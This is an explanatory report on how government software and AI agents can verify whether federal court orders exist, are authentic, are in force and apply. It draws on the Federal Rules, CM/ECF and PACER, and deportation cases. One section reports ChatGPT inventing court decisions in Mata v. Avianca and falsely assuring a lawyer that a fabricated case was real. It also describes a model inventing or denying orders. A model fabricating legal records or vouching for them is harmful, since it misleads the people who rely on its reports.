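# How automated government systems can verify court orders

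## Court orders, court records and the systems that must obey them

A court order is a binding direction by a judge. It may settle a small point of procedure, such as a filing deadline, or forbid a government agency from carrying out a policy across a whole state. In the United States, federal agencies must obey federal court orders made against them. Officials used to carry out these orders themselves, and they could read an order or ask a lawyer what it meant. Agencies now use software for much of this work. A benefits agency may open, decide and close a claim without any employee looking at the file, so an order about such claims has little practical effect until somebody changes the software.

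An "automated government system" is any software that takes or triggers official action. A simple example is a database flag that makes a payment program skip a record. A more complex example is the "Straight Through Processing" software used by the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. The agency reported in June that the software had handled over 340,000 Medicare claims from application through adjudication, the formal decision on a claim, and that it was extending the software to certain retirement claims (Social Security Administration, 2026). It describes this work as automation and does not claim that an AI agent does it.

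An AI agent is software that acts on other software, though GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that there is no universally agreed definition. In GAO's customer service example, a chatbot can answer a question about a purchase, while an agent can process the return. Government agencies have begun to adopt agents. The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, announced in December 2025 that it was giving all its employees agentic AI for multi-step tasks, with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* (2026), from the trade publication GovCIO Media, describes the Social Security Administration as increasingly deploying generative and agentic AI, but names no agent that decides claims.

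Government-wide figures are larger and vaguer. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the official inventory of April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, and agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. The inventory does not show how many systems could breach a court order, because it includes chatbots and summarisation tools and leaves out software without AI, such as a simple payment program, that could also breach one.

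### The vocabulary of orders

The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a judgment as the official decision that finally resolves a dispute. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, use the word more broadly. *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen et al., 2026) reprints Rule 54, under which "judgment" includes any order from which a party can appeal, including some that judges issue long before a case ends.

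An injunction is an order that forbids or requires conduct. Under Rule 65, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias et al., 2026), the judge must state the terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail "the act or acts restrained or required". The order itself must contain this description, not just refer to the complaint or another document.

A temporary restraining order is a short-term emergency injunction. A judge may issue one before the other side has had a chance to answer. An order issued this way must include the date and hour of issue, and it expires at the time the judge sets, no later than 14 days after its entry in the record. The judge can extend it for good cause, and the other side can agree to a longer extension.

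The docket is the court's chronological register of the filings and orders in a case. Entry is the clerk's recording of an order on the docket. Notice is the point at which a person or agency learns of the order. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone in active concert with them, but only if they receive actual notice of it "by personal service or otherwise". A 2007 committee note, available on Justia, confirms that even a party must have actual notice. The "agents" in Rule 65 are people and organisations that act on a party's behalf. Contempt is the court's power to punish or coerce those who disobey it. A court cannot hold a software agent in contempt, so the agency and its officials must still obey the order, whatever software they use.

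A stay is a court's suspension of an order, usually while a higher court hears an appeal. Vacatur is the cancellation of an order by the court that made it or by a higher one. *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision published on FindLaw, involved both. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked a federal appeals court to stay the government's order to remove him from the country while the court reviewed his case. The appeals court refused. The Supreme Court stayed the removal, then vacated the appeals court's decision and sent the case back. Chief Justice Roberts explained that an injunction directs someone's conduct, whereas a stay suspends the source of the authority to act.

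A stay can require an agency to stop or allow it to proceed, depending on which order it suspends. If a court stays an agency's removal order, the agency must hold off on the removal, but if the court stays an injunction against the agency, the agency may go ahead. A program that scans court papers for the word "stay" therefore cannot determine whether the agency must stop or may proceed without a record of which order the stay suspends.

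### From the judge's signature to the software

Suppose three people in Ohio bring a class action, a suit on behalf of a large group, against a federal benefits agency. They complain that the agency's software cuts off disability payments as soon as a medical form is late. The judge grants a preliminary injunction, which is meant to last while the case goes on. It forbids the agency to cut off any Ohio recipient for a late form without first offering a hearing. It also gives the agency ten days to restore payments to the Ohio recipients it has cut off for that reason since 1 March. This hypothetical case follows ordinary procedure.

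A judge's written order can be narrower than the ruling she announced in court, in which case anyone working from notes of the hearing has the wrong terms. The written order may also contain a clerical mistake, such as a wrong date. Rule 60 lets the judge correct it on her own initiative, with or without notice to the parties, but copies sent out before the correction will still contain the mistake.

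The clerk then enters the order on the docket, perhaps not until Monday. Under Rule 79 (*Title X. District Courts and Clerks*, Elias et al., 2026), an entry need only "briefly show" the substance of an order and the date of entry. A line such as "Order granting in part motion for preliminary injunction" contains neither command. The clerk may also attach the wrong file or enter the order in the wrong case.

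Immediately after entering an order, the clerk must serve notice of the entry on the parties and record that service on the docket. In practice, CM/ECF, the federal courts' electronic filing system, usually e-mails the notice to the lawyers in the case. For a federal agency, these are mostly Department of Justice lawyers, and the one whose address is on file may be on leave or have changed jobs. Lack of notice generally does not extend the agency's time to appeal.

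Somebody forwards the order to the agency's counsel, who summarizes its thirty pages in a paragraph. The summary can change the order's meaning even if every file arrives intact. Counsel may take "Ohio recipient" to mean a person who lives in Ohio now, while the judge meant anyone whose claim an Ohio office handles. Counsel who is considering an appeal may also wrongly advise the agency to wait. Under Rule 62, an appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction. The mistake is easy to make because the same rule automatically delays enforcement of most other judgments for 30 days.

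An official turns counsel's paragraph into an instruction: "Hold all Ohio terminations for late forms until further notice." Staff can follow it, but it leaves out the command to restore payments, and it has no case number, date or link to the order. If an appeals court vacates the injunction six months later, an employee who finds the instruction won't be able to tell why it is there or whether to lift it.

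In the last step, an engineer changes the program, or an employee gives the instruction to an AI agent. The program may sort recipients by mailing address and miss a man whose letters go to his sister in Kentucky. Friday's batch of terminations may already be in the queue. An agent may have the new instruction in one place and the old procedure in another, with no rule for which to follow. A contractor may also be running a second copy of the program that nobody has updated.

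Each person or office that passes word of the order along this path, including the agency's lawyers, is a relay. Relays take time, and the order may legally bind the agency before they finish. The agency is a party to the case and its lawyers have had the order since Monday, so a judge may well refuse to accept an unfinished software change as an excuse.

### Four questions about any order

Before acting on a court order, an agency needs to know whether the order exists, whether the document it has is authentic, whether the order is in force, and whether it applies to the action at issue. "Authentic" means that the court named on the document issued it and that nobody has altered it since, and "in force" means that the order is binding now. People tend to treat these as one question because a lawyer with the case file open can often answer them all in a minute. Software has to check each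 one separately because a "yes" to one does not answer the next.

A court order can exist even though the document an agency receives is not a true copy of it. In the Ohio case, the docket lists an injunction, so the judge certainly made one. But the PDF e-mailed to the benefits office has an extra sentence that directs the restored payments to a new bank account.

An authentic court order may no longer be in force. Suppose the judge had first issued a temporary restraining order without hearing from the agency, and the benefits office downloaded a perfect copy from the court. If nobody extends the order, it no longer binds anyone on the sixteenth day after entry, even though the copy hasn't changed. Similarly, the appeals court's refusal in Nken's case is still a genuine court document, although the Supreme Court vacated it years ago.

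An order in force also does not cover everything the agency does. The Ohio injunction does not protect a recipient in Indiana whose form is late, or an Ohio recipient whose payments end because she has gone back to work. A system has to match on both the state and the late form, because matching on only one would get one of these cases wrong.

A document's exact match with the details of a case is not evidence that a court order exists. Lawyers often submit a proposed order, which is a draft for the judge to sign. The draft in the Ohio case might name the agency, the program and the recipients correctly, but the judge might never sign it.

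Some of the answers can also go out of date. Once the agency has established that the judge signed the injunction, that remains true. But the injunction's terms, and whether it still binds, can change within days of a check, because under Rule 54 a judge may revise an order that settles only part of a case at any time before the judgment that ends the case.

### Two errors and two kinds of command

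A system can go wrong by obeying something that is not a binding order, such as a forgery, an unsigned draft or an injunction that a higher court has vacated. It can also disregard a binding order. In the Ohio case, the first error might send public money to a forger or keep payments going to people who no longer qualify. The second leaves disabled people without income and exposes the agency to contempt.

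Stricter checking reduces the risk of obeying a forged order but increases the risk of not obeying a genuine one in time. If the benefits office waits for a certified paper copy before acting, few forgeries will get through, but the terminations will continue while genuine orders are in the post. If it acts on every attachment with a court's name at the top, it will carry out genuine orders at once, but forged ones too.

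When an agency doubts an order that forbids something, pausing is often a workable response. While an official checks the Ohio injunction, the agency can hold back the disputed terminations for a day or two. If the injunction is genuine, the agency has complied with that part of it. If not, the agency has lost some time and perhaps some money, and it can resume the terminations.

The command to restore payments, by contrast, requires action. A system that stops and waits restores nothing, and on the eleventh day waiting breaches the order. Under Rule 70, when a party fails to perform a specific act that a judgment requires, the court may have somebody else do it at that party's expense and may also hold the party in contempt. The U.S. Courts glossary defines an injunction only as an order that prevents action. A designer who relied on that definition might build only a stop switch, which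 would leave half of the Ohio injunction without effect.

Even when an order forbids something, somebody has to decide exactly what should stop. The Ohio judge forbade certain terminations, so switching off the part of the program that terminates payments is a safe response. Shutting down the whole claims system is unsafe because nobody would be paid, including the recipients the judge meant to protect.

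The difference between orders that forbid an action and orders that require one also matters when an order is forged. A forged order that forbids a termination delays the agency, which can usually make up for the delay, but one that requires it to pay a stranger or hand over a confidential file can do irreversible damage.

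## Whether an order exists

A court order comes into being when a judge pronounces it, either aloud in the courtroom or in writing. Entry on the docket and notice to the agency are separate events. On a quiet weekday all three can happen within minutes, so people seldom distinguish them.

In the Ohio case, suppose the judge announces the injunction on Friday afternoon and the clerk enters it on Monday morning. The order exists all weekend but does not appear on the docket. The agency's lawyer was in the courtroom, and the law ordinarily attributes a lawyer's knowledge to the client, so the agency has had notice since Friday. Under Rule 65(d)(2), that notice is enough to bind the agency before the clerk enters the order. A program that searched the docket on Saturday and reported "no order" would miss an injunction that the agency already had to obey.

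People can also receive notice of an order at different times. For example, a contractor that runs a second copy of a benefits program and had nobody in the courtroom may learn of an injunction later than the agency does. During that gap, the agency has a duty to obey the injunction, but the contractor may not have one yet.

The date of entry matters mostly for other purposes, above all the deadline for an appeal. Rule 58, as reprinted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, sets the date of entry. Some judgments need no separate document and count as entered once the clerk dockets them. The rest must be docketed too, but don't count as entered until the court also sets them out in a separate document or 150 days pass after docketing. Before 2002 there was no 150-day limit. FDLI's *Some Appeal-Endangering Nuances of the Federal "Separate Document" Rule* (2024) quotes Judge Richard Posner's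 complaint that a losing party then "had forever to appeal".

Litigants can misjudge when the 150 days begin. Judges Nguyen and Rawlinson (2018) disagreed about a civil rights case in which the trial court never entered a separate judgment on the jury's verdict. Nguyen, for the majority, counted the 150 days from the entry of the verdict and dismissed the appeal as late. The legal date of a judgment can therefore fall five months after the clerk's docket entry. A system with one date field per order will eventually use that date for the wrong purpose. It needs to record separately when the judge gave the order, when the clerk entered it and when each office learned of it.

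### The spoken order in J.G.G. v. Trump

The best-known recent dispute over a spoken order began on Saturday, 15 March 2025. The president had invoked the Alien Enemies Act against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, and the government was preparing to fly detainees to El Salvador. Lawyers for five of them sued in Washington. The appeals court opinions in *In re Donald Trump* (Rao, Walker and Childs, 2026) deal with what followed. At 9:40 a.m. Judge James Boasberg barred the government from removing the five for 14 days. At 5 p.m. he held a hearing on whether to protect everyone in the same position, then adjourned until 6 p.m. so the government's lawyer could find out whether any flights were planned. Two planes left during the adjournment.

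When the hearing resumed, Boasberg told the lawyer to inform his clients immediately that any plane carrying these people, on the ground or in the air, had to return to the United States. He let them choose how to comply, whether by turning a plane around or "not embarking anyone on the plane". He also promised a minute order, a short written order on the docket, "so you don't have to race to write it down". The written order, issued less than an hour later, barred the government for 14 days from removing class members under the president's proclamation. It did not mention planes or returning anyone. Several hours later the two planes reached El Salvador, where the authorities put most of the men in prison.

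Even the transcript is a poor source for the spoken order. The word in the transcript is "embarking", but people on a plane in flight have already embarked, and both Judge Walker and the plaintiffs read it as "disembarking". A program that searched the transcript would find an instruction not to put people on a plane. The transcript was also not available until the next day, so a program could not have searched it that night.

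The government denies violating either order (AP, 2026). In the days after the flights, it argued that only the written order bound it, because a spoken direction is not enforceable as an injunction. The written order forbade "removing" people, and the government read this as not covering the men on the two planes because they had already left US territory.

Judge Walker reached a similar result through different reasoning. In a concurrence excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit (2-1): Contempt Proceedings Regarding Tren de Aragua Deportations* (2026), he treated the spoken order as in effect until the written one replaced it. He read the remark about not racing to write it down as notice to the lawyers that the written text would be the one that counted. He concluded that the government broke neither order, because nobody left the planes in the short time before the replacement.

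Judge Rao, who wrote for the majority, relied more on the order's lack of clarity. Criminal contempt requires a clear and specific order, and courts resolve ambiguities in favor of the accused. The plaintiffs had asked for a ban on removals and for the return of anyone already removed but still in US custody. The written order granted only the ban. Boasberg had also said at the hearing that he was unsure what he could do once the men were out of the country.

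In the ACLU's *Respondents' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the plaintiffs answer that the written order incorporated the spoken terms by opening with the words "[a]s discussed in today's hearing". Judge Childs agreed in dissent. The plaintiffs also find it implausible that the judge who issued the order gave an emphatic spoken order and changed his mind within half an hour, when he had said he was worried about losing jurisdiction once the men were in foreign hands.

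They also rely on what government lawyers understood at the time. Erez Reuveni, then a Justice Department lawyer on the case and later a whistleblower, e-mailed the agencies that evening asking them to confirm that nobody covered by the order would leave the planes. According to the ACLU petition, he got no reply until the next day. The planes stood in Honduras for hours, so the government had time to ask the judge what he meant.

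The plaintiffs have the better argument that the spoken order existed, and even Walker did not treat it as void. It is harder to say whether the narrower written order cancelled part of it. But Rao was deciding whether a court could punish officials afterwards, when doubts count in the officials' favor. An agency deciding at eight in the evening whether to unload a plane is in a different position, because it can keep the doors shut and call the court. The agency's system should record a spoken order as soon as a lawyer reports it, flag it as awaiting written text, and refer any difference between the spoken and written versions to a person.

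The contempt litigation has outlasted the order by more than a year. The Supreme Court vacated the written order in April 2025 because the plaintiffs had used the wrong kind of lawsuit in the wrong court. On 16 April Boasberg nonetheless found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt while the order stood. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated that finding in August. Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) reports that the full court voted 8–3 in November not to reinstate it, though several judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry. He resumed it, and the appeals court paused it in December.

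Rao and Walker ordered an end to the inquiry on 14 April 2026, over Childs's dissent. On 22 June, in an order also titled *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026), the D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case before all its eligible judges, vacated the April order and kept the December freeze in place. The full court heard three hours of argument on 29 September, and AP described the judges as often deeply skeptical of the government's case. The court had not ruled by early October, so no decision in force settles whether the written order displaced the spoken one.

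Other areas of law give spoken orders more weight. Under precedent in the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighboring states, the sentence a judge announces in court takes priority over the written judgment. *Full 4th Circ. Rejects Sentencing Case, But Concerns Raised* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that a group of that court's judges called for this precedent to be reconsidered in April 2026. One separate opinion, on FindLaw, points out that courts, prisons and probation offices all work from the written judgment. Software does too. That is a good reason to put spoken orders in writing quickly, but it does not entitle an agency to ignore them in the meantime.

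### Orders that a document search misses

Both of Boasberg's written orders that Saturday were minute orders. In many federal courts, a minute order has no attached document, and the docket entry's text is the whole order. Software that collects orders by downloading PDFs would miss both, including one that the parties have now fought over for eighteen months.

It would also be wrong to treat every docket entry as an order, because clerks also record that a hearing took place or that a lawyer appeared. Some of these notes summarize the judge's decision without being the decision. Because Rule 79 requires only a brief description, "Motion granted" may be the entire ruling or a label for a thirty-page document. A system has to keep the entry's text and any attachment together, and ask a person when it can't tell which contains the order. A text-only ruling can also delay the appeal deadline.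 If Rule 58 requires a separate document, the docket entry doesn't count as one, so the time to appeal starts when the court issues that document or 150 days after the entry, whichever comes first.

Sealed orders are even harder to verify. A judge may seal a single order or a whole case, for instance to protect a witness or an investigation. The public docket may then skip a number, or the case may not appear at all, and a clerk may be unable to acknowledge that the order exists. Some courts also keep their most sensitive files outside CM/ECF. An outsider who asks about a sealed case can therefore get the same answer as if the case had never been filed.

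The notice requirement partly protects an agency from a sealed injunction, which does not bind the agency until someone notifies it. Once the agency's lawyer knows about the order, the seal may forbid her to show it to the engineer who must change the software, or to record the reason for a hold in a database that hundreds of employees can read. She can ask the judge for permission to disclose only the command, without the parties or the facts. The system then needs to allow a hold with a responsible lawyer and a review date but no public explanation.

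A standing order applies to a category of cases, including cases that nobody has filed yet. In May 2025 Chief Judge George Russell of the federal trial court in Maryland issued one for immigration detainees who file habeas petitions, which ask a court to review whether a detention is lawful. Once a detainee filed, the order automatically barred the government from removing him from the country until 4 p.m. on the second business day afterwards. Petitions had been arriving at night and on weekends, and the judges wanted time to read them before the petitioners were removed.

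A court issues such an order once, months before most of the people it protects have gone to court. The ban can then apply to a petitioner before any judge has looked at the petition. A program that searched only the detainee's own case for a judge's ruling could find just the petition and wrongly report that he had no protection. The program would need a record of the standing order, and it would have to treat the petition as the event that triggers the order and calculate the deadline from the time of filing. The agency may have known about the standing order for months and still not know that someone filed a petition last night.

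The Justice Department sued the Maryland court's judges over the standing order in June 2025. Judge Thomas Cullen, a Virginia judge assigned to the case, dismissed the suit that August, and the government appealed to the Fourth Circuit. A system that relied on the order would therefore have to track the appeal as well as new petitions.

### When notice comes too late

On the morning of 7 May 2025, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to keep Jordin Melgar-Salmeron, a Salvadoran detainee, in the United States. His deportation flight left Louisiana 28 minutes later with him on board. Politico's *A court halted his deportation* (2025) quotes the letter in which Kitty Lees, a Justice Department lawyer, explained to the court what had happened.

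ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had listed him for the 7 May flight weeks earlier. But its Buffalo office, which handled his case, had written 9 May in his file, and the Justice Department gave the court that date. The government had also assured the court that it would not remove him before 8 May. On 6 and 7 May the flight office e-mailed the passenger list to Buffalo, where software forwarded it to four officers. None of them was assigned to the case, and none passed it on.

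The last error is the most instructive for designing an automated check. Melgar-Salmeron did not appear when staff were boarding passengers, so they struck him from the list as a no-show. They found him on a second sweep of the building and put him on the plane, but nobody restored his name to the list. If a computer had received the court's order within seconds and compared it with the revised list, it would have found no match and raised no alarm. Faster notice would have helped only if the agency also had an accurate record of who was on the plane.

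Star-Telegram's *Failed plane and bus trips* (2026), a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, describes how ICE deported Lazaro Romero León, a Cuban, to Mexico despite a court order. On Friday, 13 February 2026, Judge Hernán Vera barred his removal to Mexico in bold letters, but ICE deported him within days. After the judge demanded an explanation, Dade Gomez, an ICE deportation officer, filed a declaration. An ICE official told the court that nobody had transmitted the order until the morning after the deportation because of the "large volume of district court orders received that weekend".

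Getting him back was much harder than holding him would have been. Mexican officials would not accept his papers for a flight, and when his public defender bought him a bus ticket, the authorities took him off the bus at a checkpoint. By the end of April he was sleeping on a stranger's patio in southern Mexico. Vera said the same kind of mistake had happened in two of his other cases, though the government had quickly returned those people.

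The volume of orders is a plausible explanation for late notice but a weak excuse, because an agency that receives orders at weekends can staff an inbox at weekends. Late notice is also only part of the wider problem. The ACLU petition cites a Minnesota judge's list of 209 court orders that ICE violated in 142 cases in January and February 2026. Of those violations, 113 came after the judge in the case had demanded an explanation. The figures don't show which orders arrived late and which ones officials had read and did not follow, and better transmission would prevent only the violations caused by late arrival.

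### Why a search that finds nothing proves little

An agency can prove that an order exists by finding one reliable record of it, but to prove that none exists, it has to rule out every place where one might be. The more complete a source is, the more the agency can infer from finding nothing in it.

Suppose an agency plans to remove 1,000 people, and court orders protect 100 of them. A database with 95 percent of the orders will flag 95 people and return nothing for the other 905. Five of those 905 have an order, or about one in 180. If the database has only half of the orders, 50 of the 950 people it doesn't flag have one, or about one in 19. An employee sees the same "no results" screen in both cases, and so cannot judge the risk without knowing what share of the orders the database contains.

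A database's average coverage can mislead because the missing orders are mostly the newest, which are the ones that matter on the morning of a flight. A database may hold 99 percent of all orders ever made and almost none from the last half hour. Melgar-Salmeron's plane left 28 minutes after the court issued his order.

Even when the source is complete, a search can miss an order if it uses the wrong terms. Court papers identify one plaintiff by the initials J.G.G. and use a pseudonym for Daniel Lozano-Camargo, whom the government deported in breach of a settlement. Boasberg's evening order protected a class without listing its members, so a search by name would have missed most of the people on the planes. Searching by location can also fail. ICE arrested Romero León in Puerto Rico and moved him to California and then to Arizona, but a judge in Los Angeles issued the order. A search limited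 to the federal court in Arizona would have missed it.

The law could make it much safer to rely on a search that finds no order. In many land registration systems, a buyer can largely rely on a search that finds no competing claims, because the law gives most unregistered claims little effect against the buyer. A federal injunction, however, can bind an agency as soon as its lawyer hears it, even if no one has registered it. Congress could make registration a condition of an injunction taking effect, but then a person in urgent danger would have no protection until a clerk entered the order.

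Without such a law, a system should report only what it has checked. For example, it could report "No order in this case on this court's docket at 10:14 a.m." Someone can verify that statement, and the timestamp makes clear that it may become outdated. Few systems could support the much broader claim that no order exists.

### Rulings invented by language models

A language model that answers from memory can also invent an order that no judge made. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, with named judges and quotations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

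Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, and it had passed several hundred entries by the end of 2025. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many filings used the same tools without trouble, so the count doesn't give an error rate. Newer models may also invent less than the ones behind the early cases. Most of the invented decisions were precedents that a lawyer wanted for an argument, not injunctions against an agency.

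The risk still carries over because in both cases the model produces text that resembles a court record without consulting one. If asked whether any order protects a particular detainee, it might invent a plausible case number. An employee could catch that error by looking the number up. The model might also wrongly answer "no", which is worse because it leaves her nothing to look up. Even if a model could recall its training data perfectly, that data would not include orders made after training ended, including the most recent ones, which the agency needs most.

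Asking the model to check its own answer does not help, as the lawyers in *Mata* found. A workable design uses the model to suggest where to look, but not to decide whether an order exists. The model must give the court, case number and docket entry for every order it reports, and a separate program must retrieve that entry from the court before anyone acts on the order. If the system reports that no order exists, it must produce a record of an actual search, including the sources searched and the time.

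## What the federal court docket can and cannot confirm

For most federal orders, that entry is in CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), which holds the docket and documents in each case. According to U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Program*, part of the judiciary's budget request for 2027, every federal court except the Supreme Court uses CM/ECF to manage its work. A program that checks only CM/ECF can therefore miss a Supreme Court order that suspends an injunction, at least until someone files a copy in the lower court. It will also miss state court orders.

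### From login to notice

The *ECF User Manual* (2021) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern and Western Districts of Kentucky generally limits electronic filing to lawyers with a login from the court. People without a lawyer usually file on paper, and the clerk's office scans the pages. To file electronically, a lawyer chooses the type of document from a menu, selects the case and the party, uploads a PDF and checks the docket text. The filing system, CM/ECF, then adds an entry to the docket. Judges and court staff enter orders in the same system.

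The docket also contains draft orders that no judge has issued. In Kentucky, a lawyer who files a motion must attach a proposed order, which may have the word "ORDER" in capitals at the top. Software should check who filed a document and which menu option they chose when filing it, because a draft and a ruling can have the same title.

CM/ECF generates a Notice of Electronic Filing as soon as someone files a document. The notice includes the time of filing, the date of entry, the docket text, the names of the filer and the recipients, and a link to the document. CM/ECF e-mails the notice to the lawyers in the case who have registered for electronic notice. The benefits office and the engineer who maintains its software don't receive it unless a lawyer adds their addresses or forwards the message.

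Having an account doesn't guarantee notice. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Indiana warns that people with limited accounts must add each case to their account to automatically receive notices of most filings, even if they have filed a formal request for notice. Appeals courts call the message a "Notice of Docket Activity", according to an archived PACER page from 2009, so an e-mail filter that catches only "Notice of Electronic Filing" would miss the message about an appeals court's stay.

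The link in the notice gives each recipient one "free look" at the document. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of North Dakota's *Notice of Electronic Filing* explains that the free look works only from the e-mailed notice. Security software that opens links to scan them can use up the free look before the lawyer reads the message, so an agency's system should save the PDF the first time anything opens the link. In Kentucky, the parties receive a notice of a sealed document, but the link does not work, and the filer has to deliver the document some other way.

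A lawyer who can't find a notice can check whether the court sent one. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Colorado's *Notice of Electronic Filing Verification* shows how to do this using the docket report. The check can confirm that CM/ECF sent the notice, but not that anyone opened it.

### The stamp and the page header

Each notice of a filed document includes an electronic document stamp, a string of characters that CM/ECF assigns to the document at filing. If anyone later replaces or modifies the PDF, CM/ECF creates a new stamp that doesn't match the original. *Verify a Document*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes a tool that compares the two stamps. The user enters a case number and a document number, and the tool displays the docket text, both stamps and whether they match.

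The tool tests the court's stored copy and does not accept files, so it can't directly test a PDF that arrived by e-mail. In the Ohio case, where a forger added a sentence about a new bank account, the tool would report a perfect match because the court's copy is untouched. To catch the forgery, an employee has to download the court's copy and compare it with the one in the e-mail. *Local Rule L.R. 5-4.7.2* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California likewise treats the stamp as a way to confirm authenticity with the clerk.

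The stamp also covers only documents, so a minute order entered only as docket text doesn't have one. Because CM/ECF stamps whatever people file, a lawyer's unsigned draft order gets a stamp just as valid as the one on the judge's order.

The header is the line across the top of each page with the case number, document number, filing date and page number. CM/ECF adds it dynamically, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin notes, and users can choose to download a document without it. Two genuine downloads of the same order can therefore be different files. A program that compares those files bit by bit would wrongly flag a genuine order, so it has to compare the text beneath the header instead. Anyone can type a header onto a forgery, but even a forged header gives a case and document number to look up.

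### What PACER shows and what it costs

PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records) gives the public paid access to CM/ECF. It shows the docket, the parties and their lawyers, and most documents that are not under seal. It handled over 621 million requests for case information in the 2025 fiscal year.

PACER charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for a docket sheet or a single document other than a transcript. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) announces that the fee will rise to 12 cents on 1 January 2027, which will raise the maximum to $3.60. Users who accrue $30 or less in charges in a quarter pay nothing, and that allowance will rise to $40.

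These sums are trivial for a lawyer but can be large for a program. Software that downloaded a long docket every ten minutes would make 144 requests and spend $432 a day on one case. Requesting only the entries added since its last visit, which often fill a single page, would reduce that to about $14 but would miss changes to older entries.

According to the Kentucky manual, the public also can't freely open the files of Social Security appeals and immigration cases from outside the courthouse. These are some of the cases that matter most here. Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets remote users read the docket and the judge's orders in such cases, but not the rest of the file. A program might find an order that grants "the relief requested in the petition" and be unable to read the petition, though the agency's own lawyers in the case can open it.

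Each court has its own installation of CM/ECF, with its own web address and local settings. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, these installations hold 65 million cases and 1.7 billion docket entries across more than 200 courts. Case numbers repeat from one court to another, so a system has to store the court's name with the number. Courts may also use different menu labels for the same kind of order, so a system can't rely on one label for all of them. Some courts are leaving CM/ECF. Bloomberg Law reported that the Ninth Circuit, the largest federal appeals court, planned to move to a newer cloud-based system by the end of 2025.

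### What a program can obtain today

The PACER Case Locator is a national index of cases that programs can search by party name or case number. It could help in a case like Romero León's, where the order came from a court in another state. But courts send their data to the index overnight, so a petition filed in the evening may not appear until the next day. The index also doesn't list orders, so a program that finds a case still has to get the docket from the court.

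Many courts also publish free RSS feeds, which list recent docket entries in a format software can read. Each court decides whether to offer a feed and which kinds of entry to include. A feed item usually has the case number, a short label such as "Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction" and a link, but not the full docket text. Items drop off after about a day, so a program that is offline for a weekend can miss Friday's orders.

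The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, runs the largest free alternative to PACER. Its RECAP browser extension copies dockets and documents that users buy on PACER into a public archive. The project also collects court feeds and lets lawyers forward their notices automatically. People can subscribe to alerts for a particular docket, and software can receive them directly. Coverage depends on what contributors read, so a famous lawsuit may appear in the archive within minutes, while a detainee's petition that nobody else has opened may be missing or incomplete.

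| Source | Coverage | Usual delay | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of Electronic Filing | Cases in which the recipient has registered | Minutes | Docket text, link and any stamp |
| Docket report through PACER | One case in one court | None once the clerk enters the order | The public docket |
| PACER Case Locator | Nearly all federal courts below the Supreme Court | Overnight | Case numbers and party names |
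| Court RSS feed | Courts that offer one, sometimes only for certain entries | Minutes to an hour or more | Case number, short label and link |
| RECAP archive and alerts | Whatever users, feeds and forwarded notices supply | Minutes, or never | Docket entries and some documents |

Only the first two sources are both prompt and reasonably complete, and the first works only for people connected with the case. An hourly feed would have been too slow to stop Melgar-Salmeron's flight.

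Any of these sources can also stop working. *PACER Experiences Outages Of Some Court Dockets* (Perez, 2026) reports that technical errors kept some users out of certain dockets on 23 and 24 September 2026. In October, *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (U.S. Courts, 2026) announced that an incident at BAE Systems, a contractor, had disrupted the center that sends notices for all federal bankruptcy courts. U.S. Courts later announced that the center was back online. An agency waiting for those notices could have wrongly assumed that there was nothing new to report. Software should record a failed request as "not checked" rather than "no order found".

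### Reading one docket entry

Suppose the judge in the Ohio case signs the injunction on Friday, 5 June 2026, and the clerk enters it on Monday. The entry might look like this:

> 06/08/2026 | 41 | OPINION AND ORDER granting in part 12 Motion for Preliminary Injunction. Defendant to file status report by 6/19/2026. Signed by Judge A. Smith on 6/5/2026. (kl) (Entered: 06/08/2026)

Software can reliably extract the entry number, the filing date, the date of entry and the links to the order and to motion 12. It can usually also extract the judge's name and the date of signature, although clerks enter these as free text and word them differently. Together with the menu label, this information is enough to establish that the court has recorded an order on a request for an injunction.

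The judge's commands, including the one to restore payments within ten days, appear only in the PDF. If those ten days run from Friday, the agency has until 15 June. A program that searched the docket text for a deadline would find 19 June, the date for the status report, and could schedule the payments four days late.

A language model could read the PDF and propose the missing details, but it would be interpreting the order rather than reading a field the court had filled in. Entry 41 may also remain unchanged if an appeals court suspends the injunction, because the appeals court enters the stay on its own docket under a different case number.

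### The breaches of 2020 and 2025

All these checks assume that CM/ECF itself is sound. In U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021), the judiciary announced new protections for sensitive documents after hackers planted malicious code in products from SolarWinds, a software company with many government customers. The judiciary's statement, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *U.S. Courts*, mentioned "an apparent compromise of the confidentiality of the CM/ECF system" and a continuing investigation. The US government blamed Russian hackers for the SolarWinds attack. In 2022 Representative Jerry Nadler said that three unnamed foreign actors had breached the courts' system in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Actor's Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data* (2025).

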